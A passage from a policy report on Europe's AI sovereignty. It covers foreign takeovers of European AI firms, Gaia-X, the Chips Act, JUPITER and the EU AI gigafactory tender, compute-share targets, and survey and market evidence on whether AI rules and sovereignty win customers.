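| DeepMind (Britain) | AI research | Google (US) | 2014 | About £400 million |
| Silo AI (Finland) | Language models and consulting | AMD (US) | 2024 | $665 million |
| Graphcore (Britain) | AI chips | SoftBank (Japan) | 2024 | Not published |
| Unbabel (Portugal) | Translation | TransPerfect (US) | 2025 | Not published |
| Sana (Sweden) | AI for office work | Workday (US) | 2025 | $1.1 billion |

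DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was Europe's greatest loss. Its London researchers later built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and now lead the development of Google's Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, sold the company because Google's money and computers would speed up the research. Britain was still in the EU, but the GDPR took effect four years after the sale and the AI Act ten years after, so neither law can explain it.

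Graphcore designed a well-regarded AI chip but had too few customers. In 2022 it had sales of $2.7 million and lost more than $200 million. Most programmers already used Nvidia's software, and switching would have meant rewriting their code.

American companies now own two European AI companies that worked on public projects, Silo AI and Unbabel. Silo AI had trained its Poro model with Finnish researchers on LUMI, a European public supercomputer, and it helps to lead OpenEuroLLM. Unbabel was a main partner in EuroLLM. The models remain free for anyone to use, so taxpayers kept what they had paid for, but the experience of the people who built them now benefits an American owner first.

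Selling a company to a foreign buyer can still help Europe. Most of Silo AI's staff stayed in Finland, and founders who have sold a company often invest in new ones. Blocking foreign takeovers could worsen the capital shortage by leaving investors with fewer buyers.

### Success in a specialised field

In October 2026 the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more AI chips to the country. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) called the partnership sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications.

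Björn Ommer's research group in Germany developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022 that became one of the most widely used open models. Three of his former researchers, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, helped found Black Forest Labs in Freiburg in 2024. Its FLUX models create and edit images. In December 2025 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, when it had well under a hundred staff. Meta, which has far more computing power, agreed to pay it a reported $140 million over two years for its technology.

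Image generation was relatively cheap, so a few excellent European researchers could compete with much richer companies. The final training of the first Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 in computing. At the start, Ommer's researchers still depended on Stability AI, a British start-up, to pay for computing that their university couldn't provide. The AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content costs little compared with training.

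Black Forest Labs may find it harder to keep its lead. Google and OpenAI now build image generation into their general models, which many customers already pay for. If the best images start to come from the largest general models, Black Forest Labs will need much more computing power to keep up, as Mistral does now.

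## What have public programmes for sovereign AI bought so far?

European governments have bought some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and start-ups can train small models on them for free. The larger programmes have delivered much less than politicians promised. Gaia-X did not produce a European cloud, the 2023 Chips Act will probably miss its main target by a wide margin, and nobody had won a contract to build an AI gigafactory by early December 2026. AI regulation had little to do with these shortfalls. More often, the EU set a goal for a whole industry while controlling only a small part of the money needed to reach it.

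### Gaia-X

Germany presented Gaia-X in October 2019, and France joined the following year. The plan was for a federation in which existing cloud providers would keep their own data centres but follow common rules, so that customers could compare them, switch between them and share data safely. A car maker could then let a supplier on another cloud read the quality records for one part without handing over its other files. Many people expected a European cloud company instead, because politicians described Gaia-X as Europe's answer to Amazon and Microsoft.

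The Gaia-X association had 22 founding members, 11 German and 11 French, but it soon admitted Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Alibaba and Huawei from China. Only European companies could sit on its board, though foreign members could join the working groups that wrote the technical rules. Supporters argued that most European customers already used American clouds, so a standard that left them out would have few users. Critics replied that the market leaders had no reason to make it easier for customers to leave. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, quit in November 2021 over the foreign companies' influence.

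The supporters were right about data sharing, which becomes more useful as more companies take part. But a common standard can't create a supplier outside American jurisdiction, and it gave European providers neither customers nor capital. Their market share had already halved by 2022 and hasn't recovered. Germany put well over €100 million into related projects, but OVHcloud alone spends more than twice as much on equipment every year.

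The Gaia-X association still exists. It publishes rules for describing cloud services in a form that software can check, and defines labels for services that comply. The highest label is for providers that have their headquarters in Europe and can protect data from foreign access. Car makers and their suppliers exchange data through Catena-X, the best-known network to build on Gaia-X's ideas. Catena-X is useful to the car industry, but it is far from what the public expected of Gaia-X.

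### The Chips Act

By 2030, the EU wants to make 20% of the world's semiconductors by value, about twice its current share. The Chips Act, in force since September 2023, was supposed to help it reach that target. In 2013, the Commission had set a 20% goal for 2020 and missed it.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that the Chips Act was very unlikely to be enough to meet its target. Its report, *The EU's strategy for microchips*, cited the Commission's own forecast that Europe's share of the world chip market would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. The target is hard to reach because the world market is also growing. If the market doubles, Europe has to quadruple the value of the chips it makes to double its share.

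The Commission was also responsible for only €4.5 billion of the estimated €86 billion in funding up to 2030, or about 5%, with member states and companies to provide the rest. The world's leading manufacturers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023 alone. A plan that relies on a few large companies can also fail when one of them withdraws. Intel promised to build factories worth €30 billion in Magdeburg, and Germany offered about €10 billion in subsidies. Intel postponed the factories in 2024 and cancelled them in 2025. Although Germany kept the subsidy money, the cancellation set Europe back several years.

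The policy has still had some success. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, supported by €5 billion in German aid. It will make car and industrial chips, which were in short supply during the pandemic, but not the advanced processors that AI developers need.

### The 2024 audit of AI spending

A year earlier, the auditors' report *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* found that the Commission had increased its own spending on AI research as planned, but that this had attracted little additional private money. The gap between American and European AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

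The EU wanted public and private AI investment to reach €20 billion a year during the 2020s. But it never agreed how much each country should contribute, and the Commission had no good system for checking progress. The auditors also found that EU-funded testing facilities had started slowly and that innovators had received only modest equity funding, which is money invested in exchange for shares.

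The research may still have been good value, because results can take longer to appear than the few years the auditors examined. But grants alone did not produce an AI industry, and the Commission has since put more emphasis on computing.

### JUPITER and the AI factories

An AI factory combines a supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. Europe funds 19 of them, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and national governments jointly buy supercomputers, runs the programme.

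The most powerful machine is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which cost about €500 million and opened in September 2025. It ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second European machine of this class, Alice Recoque, should follow in France in 2027.

JUPITER is a clear success for a public programme, because governments paid for a machine and it was delivered. It is less impressive for training frontier models. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rules for the gigafactory competition, put its capacity at about 24,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, the whole machine could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than three years, and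 climate scientists and physicists also need the machine.

A world ranking is a poor measure of how much companies use these machines. Start-ups and smaller firms can apply for free computing time, and the fast route offers up to 50,000 chip-hours. At €2 per chip-hour, the maximum is worth €100,000. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a company's documents, but less than half of what the final training run of a 7-billion-parameter model like Teuken-7B would need. Companies that need more time must submit a more detailed application.

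Some firms have used public machines for larger projects. Mistral used Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Bologna, to help develop its first model in 2023. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, won two million chip-hours in an EU competition and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on LUMI in Finland. A good team can therefore turn public computing into a product, but such examples are few, and a company can't plan a commercial service around a grant of computing time that soon runs out.

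JUPITER also shows how hard it is to replace foreign chips. It runs on Nvidia processors. A smaller section was meant to use Rhea, a processor designed by the French company SiPearl, but Rhea fell years behind schedule and JUPITER opened without it.

### The gigafactory call

The AI gigafactories are supposed to provide computing on a commercial scale. The first version of the plan, InvestAI in February 2025, aimed to mobilise €20 billion for them (Digital Watch, *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*). On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven sites. It hopes to combine up to €10 billion of EU and national money with at least €20 billion from private investors (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*).

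The call has two lots, for medium and large sites, and each site would grow in two phases:

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Countries that may host | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
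| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. Even so, governments would pay for only a small part of each site, which EuroHPC JU expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of what the operator spends on computing equipment, so a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion.

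Private companies finance and build the site, and governments pay only for computing time, in instalments, once it works. Suppose a large site opens with 40,000 chips, and the EU and the host country spend €400 million over five years at €2 per chip-hour. They would get 200 million chip-hours, about 11% of what the site could supply over that period. The real share would probably be smaller, because the price includes software and technical support. The operator must find customers for the rest.

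This arrangement protects taxpayers better than a grant would. If a consortium goes bankrupt during construction, governments will have paid nothing for computing time. But it leaves almost all the early risk with private investors, and the programme was created partly because Europe had difficulty attracting them.

### How much money is firm?

Of the €30 billion in the headlines, only the EU's first €1 billion, about 3%, is firmly committed. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028. Eighteen countries signed up to buy computing time together, but some were still completing their budget procedures in November.

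| Programme | Announced | Firm commitment | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act | About €86 billion by 2030 | €4.5 billion under the Commission's control, plus separate national aid | Dresden factory under construction, Magdeburg cancelled |
| JUPITER | About €500 million | The full amount | Running since 2025 |
| AI gigafactories | About €30 billion | About €1 billion from the EU, with national money to match | No contracts and no payments for computing time |
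| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | A proposal from November 2026 | None | No investments |

JUPITER cost far less than the other programmes, and governments could pay for all of it themselves. The gigafactories depend on investors, utilities, several national parliaments and the next EU budget, so announcements about them deserve more scepticism.

### The state of the bids

Companies originally had until 12 November 2026 to bid for the AI gigafactories. Three weeks before that date, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no offers and had extended the deadline to 3 December. Companies often submit large bids just before the deadline, so the lack of offers in October is weak evidence that they weren't interested.

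The further delays are more worrying. In November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for large sites then got until 30 December to prepare their proposals, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still expected to choose winners in early 2027. In July it wanted the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). That date leaves little room for further delay.

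Von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in September 2025, after 76 groups expressed interest during an informal consultation. But expressing interest requires almost nothing, while a serious bidder has to find billions of euros, a site and a large supply of electricity.

Spain and Portugal illustrate the political difficulties. Portugal planned a joint bid with Spain for a European AI gigafactory around the port of Sines, and would contribute up to €200 million to a project worth about €4 billion (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). By late October the two governments had still not reached an agreement (Economía Digital, *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA*, 2026). In November the Catalan government approved the sale of land for a site at Móra la Nova (Segre, *Aprovada la venda del sòl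 per a la gigafactoria d'IA*, 2026). The Spanish consortium includes Banco Santander, the telecoms company Telefónica and the AI start-up Multiverse Computing.

Markus Kemper, who heads the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce, expects Sines to attract German investors but worries about bureaucracy. The Portugal Brief links this worry to permits, since the winners must start operating within 18 months. Permits are also a form of regulation, but a government could issue them faster without weakening any duty in the AI Act.

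### What makes a gigafactory sovereign?

The tender requires an EU-controlled company to lead each project. Qualified staff must run the critical systems from inside the EU, and the core operating data must stay there under European law. The sites must also comply with the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission therefore treats compliance as part of sovereignty. Neither law was the stated reason for any of the delays.

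The requirements are much weaker for hardware. The Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners obtain chips, and it linked the letters to a trade deal with the United States. Bidders are encouraged to consider European chips by the second phase, but they don't have to use any. The tender's software requirements are stricter, with a European-controlled system expected to be working within four years of a site's opening.

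Large American cloud companies can also rent part of a gigafactory as "anchor customers", whose long contracts reassure lenders. The services they sell from it may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, although the site must still screen their users. If Microsoft rented half of a site in Greece, the building would be under European control, but a Greek company using Microsoft's half would still depend on Microsoft.

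The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories but asked for safeguards in a March 2026 letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*. Its members are among the sites' intended customers, so their support suggests real interest, but it doesn't show how much computing they would buy.

### The June package and the equity fund

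The Irish Times' *Europe is finally flexing its innovation muscles* (2026) welcomed the Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026 as a shift from "defensive regulation". The package's most important proposal for AI, the Cloud and AI Development Act, still needs approval from the Parliament and the Council. The Commission first outlined the law in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

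The proposed law would also influence what governments buy, through the four tiers of cloud services described earlier. Strict tiers favour suppliers outside American jurisdiction, but the strictest would create only a small market. If a country spent €1 billion a year on public cloud services and 1% of that fell in the strictest tier, in line with the Commission's estimate, the tier would be worth €10 million. That could support a specialised provider, but not a rival to Amazon. The law's effect on the market therefore depends mostly on the conditions in the middle tiers and how many services officials place there.

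In late November, the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to address the shortage of investment in critical technologies, as part of a draft law on quantum technology, EUbusiness reports. Equity investment suits a growing company better than a research grant because the company can spend the money on sales staff or chips. The public can also share in the profits if the company succeeds. A public fund with large enough stakes and the right voting rights could sometimes prevent a foreign takeover. But public investors can keep a weak company alive for political reasons, so the fund's success depends heavily on who chooses its investments.

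### Two plans for 15% of world compute

In autumn 2026, two groups of advisers independently proposed that Europe raise its share of the world's AI compute from about 5% to 15% by 2030.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published in September 2026, focuses on guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI, because a European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Stanciuc reports that Europe would use the parts of the supply chain it already controls, above all ASML's machines, as leverage. The strategy's supporters include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, who co-wrote the study of France's 50-employee threshold, and Margrethe Vestager, who ran EU competition policy for a decade.

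More computing at home would support this plan by letting Europe run foreign models on its own territory and giving it more to offer in negotiations. The strategy calls human-centred AI important but leaves it out of scope, so it can't show whether the EU's two aims are compatible.

Jim Hagemann Snabe's blueprint for industrial AI followed on 30 November. Snabe, the EU's special envoy, had planned to report in March 2027 but decided AI was moving too fast to wait. In the blueprint, he gives Europe 12 to 18 months to build momentum and accepts that it is far behind in developing AI, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He sees a better chance in applying AI to physical industries.

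The blueprint applies its three principles (human agency, shared prosperity and service to people) to six sectors: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. It proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. They include:

- raising Europe's share of world compute to 15%
- strengthening Europe's position in advanced semiconductors
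- developing AI for preventive health care
- developing AI for precision agriculture, which can adjust water or fertiliser to each part of a field
- building responsible defence systems

The blueprint also calls for a European company to design chips, and for European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity. It names four conditions for faster progress: simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Certification is the most relevant to whether regulation and sovereign capacity can coexist. A hospital might buy an AI system sooner if a trusted body had already tested it, but a slow certification process would delay the purchase.

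The focus on industry makes sense because European manufacturers have machines, engineers and data that a chatbot company lacks. But they face competition from China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial AI. He knows the business well, but Siemens could profit from his advice.

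The blueprint is not EU policy. The public can comment until 22 January 2027, and the Commission plans to assess progress in March.

### The arithmetic of 15%

If world AI compute keeps growing, Europe will have to more than triple its capacity to raise its share from 5% to 15%. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute today, of which Europe has 5. If world capacity grows fourfold, to 400 units, a 15% share would be 60 units, twelve times what Europe has now.

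| Growth in world capacity by 2030 | European capacity needed for 15% | Multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 units | 3 |
| Twofold | 30 units | 6 |
| Fourfold | 60 units | 12 |
| Tenfold | 150 units | 30 |

To grow twelvefold in four years, Europe would have to increase its capacity by about 86% a year, while world capacity grew by 41% a year. That 41% assumes the world's capacity will grow fourfold over the four years, which may be too low. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that world AI compute had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would quadruple in about 14 months, though shortages of power, chips or money could slow it down.

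Stan reports that the gigafactories would together more than double the EU's AI compute. That estimate is based on at least 100,000 chips at every site, but four of the seven need only 75,000. If the gigafactories doubled European capacity from 5 units to 10, Europe's share would still fall from 5% to 2.5% of a world total of 400, despite the largest public computing programme in its history. Other projects would have to supply the remaining 50 units.

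If €30 billion buys 5 units, the 55 additional units Europe needs would cost €330 billion. Better chips will reduce this, perhaps by half or more, but the cost would still far exceed the budget of any public programme on offer. Private investors would have to provide most of the money, and they put only about $21 billion into European AI companies in 2025.

The Commission's goal of tripling data centre capacity is closer to the 15% target than it seems. Companies usually measure capacity in megawatts, and newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. If each megawatt supported four times as much AI computing by 2030, tripling the megawatts would provide twelve times as much. But many data centres do work other than AI, and the tripling could take until 2032.

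A target based on Europe's needs would be more useful than a share of the world's computing. Europe could build enough computing for its hospitals, factories and model developers and still miss the 15% target because American companies had built more. The 20% target for chips has the same weakness, although a share does show whether Europe is keeping up.

### Would the machines have customers?

In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the think tank Open Future questions whether European customers will need this much computing of this kind. It expects American cloud companies to make up much of any shortfall in demand, since data centre operators already depend on them as customers. New European data centres often lease space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner.

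Kemper sees an absolute shortage of AI computing in Europe, and Lagarde's estimates of unmet demand support this view. Bidders must also show that they have potential customers, for example through letters of intent, and explain how they will attract more European users over time. The machines therefore seem unlikely to sit completely idle. A bigger danger is that the sites will mostly serve the American companies Europe wants to depend on less. The Commission could guard against this by publishing how many chip-hours European developers, hospitals and public bodies use at each site.

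### Seven sites or one?

Ten countries may compete to host seven sites, so each government is more likely to get one than if the EU built a single centre. This helps to explain why so many governments are willing to pay. But dividing the chips among sites would also make large training runs slower. At full size, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. In one place, these could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks, whereas a site with 100,000 would need more than nine months, even if one developer had all of it. xAI already had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site in 2025.

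Several small sites are easier to connect to the grid than one large one, and they limit the damage from a power cut or a cyberattack. They also work well for running finished models, because the chips serving a hospital in Warsaw don't need to be next to those serving a bank in Milan. The seven sites are therefore a reasonable plan for serving European users of AI, but a poor one for training a European frontier model. The tender calls for operators to try to provide large undivided blocks of computing for exceptional training runs, but the size of each site limits how large those blocks can be.

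### Imported chips

Public money for gigafactories will also increase the sales of American chip companies. Buying a chip still gives Europe more control than renting one in an American cloud, because a foreign government can't easily switch off a machine in Jülich, though it can stop the sale of replacements. A site cut off from new chips would gradually become uncompetitive but could keep essential services running in the meantime.

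The letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm make chip supplies more likely but offer little protection if Washington changes its policy. Snabe's proposed European chip designer would address only part of the problem, because Europe has no factory that can make the most advanced AI processors. The new company would probably have to order them from TSMC in Taiwan, as Nvidia does.

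## Do trust and sovereignty win customers?

European governments have begun to award cloud contracts on grounds of sovereignty, but the sums are small, and three American companies still hold about 70% of the market. There is even less evidence that AI rules help European companies win customers by making AI more trustworthy. That argument is strongest for medical devices, industrial machines and vehicles, whose buyers wanted safety certificates long before the AI Act existed.

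### From rules to sales

Supporters of the commercial case for regulation argue that rules make people trust AI and therefore use more of it, and that European companies win much of the new business because they complied first. Suppose a Spanish hospital has avoided software that predicts which patients will get worse. Once the AI Act requires the maker to test the software and let doctors overrule it, the hospital's lawyers drop their objections. The hospital then buys from a German company that has spent years preparing for the rules.

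This can go wrong at any point. The hospital may never have worried about trust, or it may lack staff who can run the software. It may also buy from an American company whose product meets the same rules.

Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* that early experience of the AI Act could make European firms the preferred suppliers of transparent and secure AI worldwide. They wrote this market analysis for the Big Data Value Association, a European network of companies and research institutes, and three of the co-authors work at DFKI. But they call this outcome "uncertain", because rules cost money and can slow experiments. That admission carries some weight, since the association's members would profit if the argument were right.

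Knowing the rules may also be a smaller advantage than it seems, because even specialists in trustworthy AI can get them wrong. Byrne and colleagues suggest that a maker of CV-screening software could reduce its duties by leaving the final hiring decision to a human, but software that ranks applicants is high-risk whoever makes that decision. An ordinary European start-up probably has little head start in understanding the rules.

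### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, the law professor who rejects the "false choice" between regulation and innovation, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad. A company may apply EU rules to all its customers because one version of a product is cheaper than two, or a foreign government may copy the law. The GDPR spread in both ways in 2018, when Microsoft extended the regulation's main privacy rights to customers worldwide and Brazil passed a similar law.

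Bradford lists five conditions for the effect:

- The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
- The rules cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Investors, by contrast, can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it difficult or expensive to make a separate product for Europe.

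AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer trains a large model once, so a copyright policy written for Europe can change the model everyone uses. But a company can easily switch off a feature for European users, as Apple did. Byrne and colleagues report that some firms have considered selling compliant versions in the EU and less restricted ones elsewhere. Even so, in 2022 the researchers Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread, particularly through large American companies with high-risk systems.

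If they are right, those American companies will be as ready for foreign copies of the Act as European ones. The Act applies to everyone who sells in the EU from the same date, so European companies gain a head start only over those that stay out of the EU market. If Brazil copied the Act, a German maker of hiring software would have its documents ready, but so would Microsoft, which could spread the cost over far more customers.

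The GDPR provides a direct test of whether buyers turn to smaller European suppliers after a new law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for their EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Website owners who worried about the law evidently felt safer with a large American company than with a small supplier.

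### Do rules make people trust AI?

Europeans like the idea of AI rules. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the US-based Pew Research Center, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People's trust in their own governments varied much more, from 89% in India to 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Greece has the same AI Act as the rest of the EU, so a strict law doesn't guarantee trust in the officials who enforce it.

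Trusting a regulator is also different from trusting a product. The polling company Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks:

| Country | Agreed in 2022 | Agreed in 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| France | 31% | 41% | +10 |
| Netherlands | 33% | 36% | +3 |
| Britain | 38% | 46% | +8 |
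| Canada | 32% | 40% | +8 |
| United States | 35% | 39% | +4 |
| China | 78% | 83% | +5 |

Approval rose by almost as much in Britain and Canada, which have no AI Act, as in Germany and France. The most likely explanation is that people everywhere had started to use chatbots. The rise shows that trust can grow without such a law, and China's high figure suggests that trust depends on much more than the legal protection of fundamental rights. The figures don't show that the Act has failed to build trust, because almost none of its duties applied in 2024 and its duties for high-risk systems still don't apply.

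### Does trust lead companies to use AI?

People who trust AI more seem to use it more. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI and 72% of employees used it regularly at work, compared with 39% and 49% in advanced economies. But use can also create trust, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, better-educated people.

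Companies' use of AI is growing quickly. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat's latest figures, which show that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark and 37.8% in Finland to 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania. EU rules can't explain why a Danish firm was eight times as likely to use AI as a Romanian one, since the AI Act and GDPR apply in both countries. A Eurobarometer poll described in *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) suggests that use has kept rising since.

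*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, finds that small companies lag behind larger ones in using AI in every country studied. It also finds that labour productivity is higher where firms use more AI, especially for image recognition and process automation. The method removes lasting differences between the groups it compares, but it can't rule out that businesses that were already improving were more likely to buy AI.

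EU firms are about as likely as American ones to use generative AI. The European Investment Bank (EIB) polled more than 12,000 EU firms and over 800 American ones between April and July 2025. The bank's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025) puts the share using generative AI at 37% in the EU and 36% in the United States. These figures are higher than Eurostat's, partly because the EIB gives more weight to companies that contribute more to the economy, which tend to be large.

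American firms use AI for more things, however. According to European Business Magazine, 81% of American companies that use AI apply it to at least three activities, compared with 55% of European ones. If those shares also hold for generative AI, about 29% of all American firms and 20% of all European firms use it that widely. European firms are behind in areas including customer service, marketing and human resources. Hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act, but most AI for marketing and customer service is not, so the Act is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

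Wider use of AI doesn't help Europe's own suppliers if companies buy it abroad. The EIB estimates that AI accounts for about 12% of the increase in EU firms' productivity since 2019, and expects generative AI to make Europe more dependent.

### Why companies decide against AI

Eurostat also asks companies that have considered AI why they don't use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), gives the answers for 2025. Only the 11.1% of firms that had considered AI answered the question, and they could choose several reasons. The last column shows their answers as shares of all firms.

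| Reason | Share of firms that had considered AI | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| AI is not useful to the company | 17.8% | 2.0% |

High cost, another possible answer, ranked below expertise, legal uncertainty and data protection, judging by the order in a summary of Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

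Legal uncertainty is therefore an obstacle, second only to a lack of skills. But even if every firm that mentioned it had used AI, adoption would have been 26% instead of 20%, still far below Denmark's. Most firms that don't use AI had never considered it. Markeviciute (2026) writes in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* that most companies recognise AI's potential value, but the Eurostat question can't show this because it leaves out firms that never considered AI.

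Critics of regulation can point out that more than half of the interested companies were worried about the law. Supporters can reply that the companies complained about a lack of clarity, which finished standards and good guidance would reduce. These answers fit either view because "legal consequences" can mean the AI Act, copyright or liability for a machine's mistakes. But they give little support to the idea that the existing rules had already reassured buyers.

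The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes the lag more to scarce capital and skills than to the AI Act. This is convincing for small companies that lack AI specialists, since changing the law won't supply those specialists.

### Is there a market for trustworthy AI?

If trust were a selling point, sales of trustworthy AI should grow faster than sales of other AI. Byrne and colleagues found no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate field, so this can't be checked. They guess that it is growing about as fast as AI in general, which would suggest that customers don't prefer trustworthy products.

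Estimates vary for the narrower market of software and services that help companies govern their AI, for example by detecting bias or keeping records. Byrne and colleagues quote one estimate of $2.1 billion worldwide for 2023 and another of $891 million for 2024. The market is unlikely to have halved in a year, so the two estimates must cover different things. Forecasts differ too, with one at $5.8 billion by 2029 and another at only $4.3 billion by 2033.

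Demand for compliance software may well grow once the high-risk rules apply. In late 2024, only 11% of financial firms said they were fully prepared for the AI Act. But a bank's spending on this software shows only that the law requires the work, not that the bank's customers want a more trustworthy loan decision.

European companies may not win this business either. One of the most successful companies to grow out of demand for GDPR compliance, the privacy software maker OneTrust, is based in Atlanta. Investors valued it at more than $5 billion in 2020. Byrne and colleagues' own example of a new service for the AI Act comes from the multinational consultancy Accenture.

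### Cloud contracts

Cloud computing offers better evidence, because researchers measure sales as well as opinions. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, while their home market grew sixfold to €61 billion. Their share of that market fell by half and has stayed at about 15% since 2022, which implies that their annual revenue rose from roughly €3 billion to €9 billion.

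American cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, more than European providers earned in all of 2024. Synergy Research Group calls this "an impossible hill to climb" for anyone challenging the leaders. It expects European providers to keep growing by serving local customers with special needs, sometimes as partners of the American companies.

Some public buyers now treat sovereignty as a requirement. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports. Post Telecom from Luxembourg, Proximus from Belgium, Scaleway from France and StackIT, the cloud business of Germany's Schwarz Group, led the winning groups. The Dutch government also signed a framework agreement with StackIT, and Denmark's state railway and several Swiss federal bodies now include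 sovereignty requirements when they buy. The buyers ask who runs the service, who holds the encryption keys, which country's law applies and how easily they could leave.

Germany has also awarded a contract worth up to €250 million for a federal AI cloud. According to *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026), a second cloud contract of the same size, for the association GovTech Deutschland, had a different buyer and different winners.

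These purchases are better evidence than any survey, but they are tiny. The Commission's contracts average at most €30 million a year, about 0.05% of the European cloud market. Synergy expected that market to reach about €76 billion in 2025, so European providers would need about €760 million a year in new business to raise their share by one percentage point. Even if governments spent the maximum on the Commission's contracts and both German ones in a single year, and all of it went to European providers, the total would be only €680 million.

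Suppliers describe much faster growth. Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing and office software, says demand has increased fivefold since Donald Trump's second term began, and T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Both have an interest in saying so, and "demand" may include enquiries that never lead to a sale. Independent figures could settle the matter, but *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) notes that American suppliers of storage equipment seldom publish separate figures for Europe. AI has pushed their worldwide sales to record levels, which could hide a loss of European customers.

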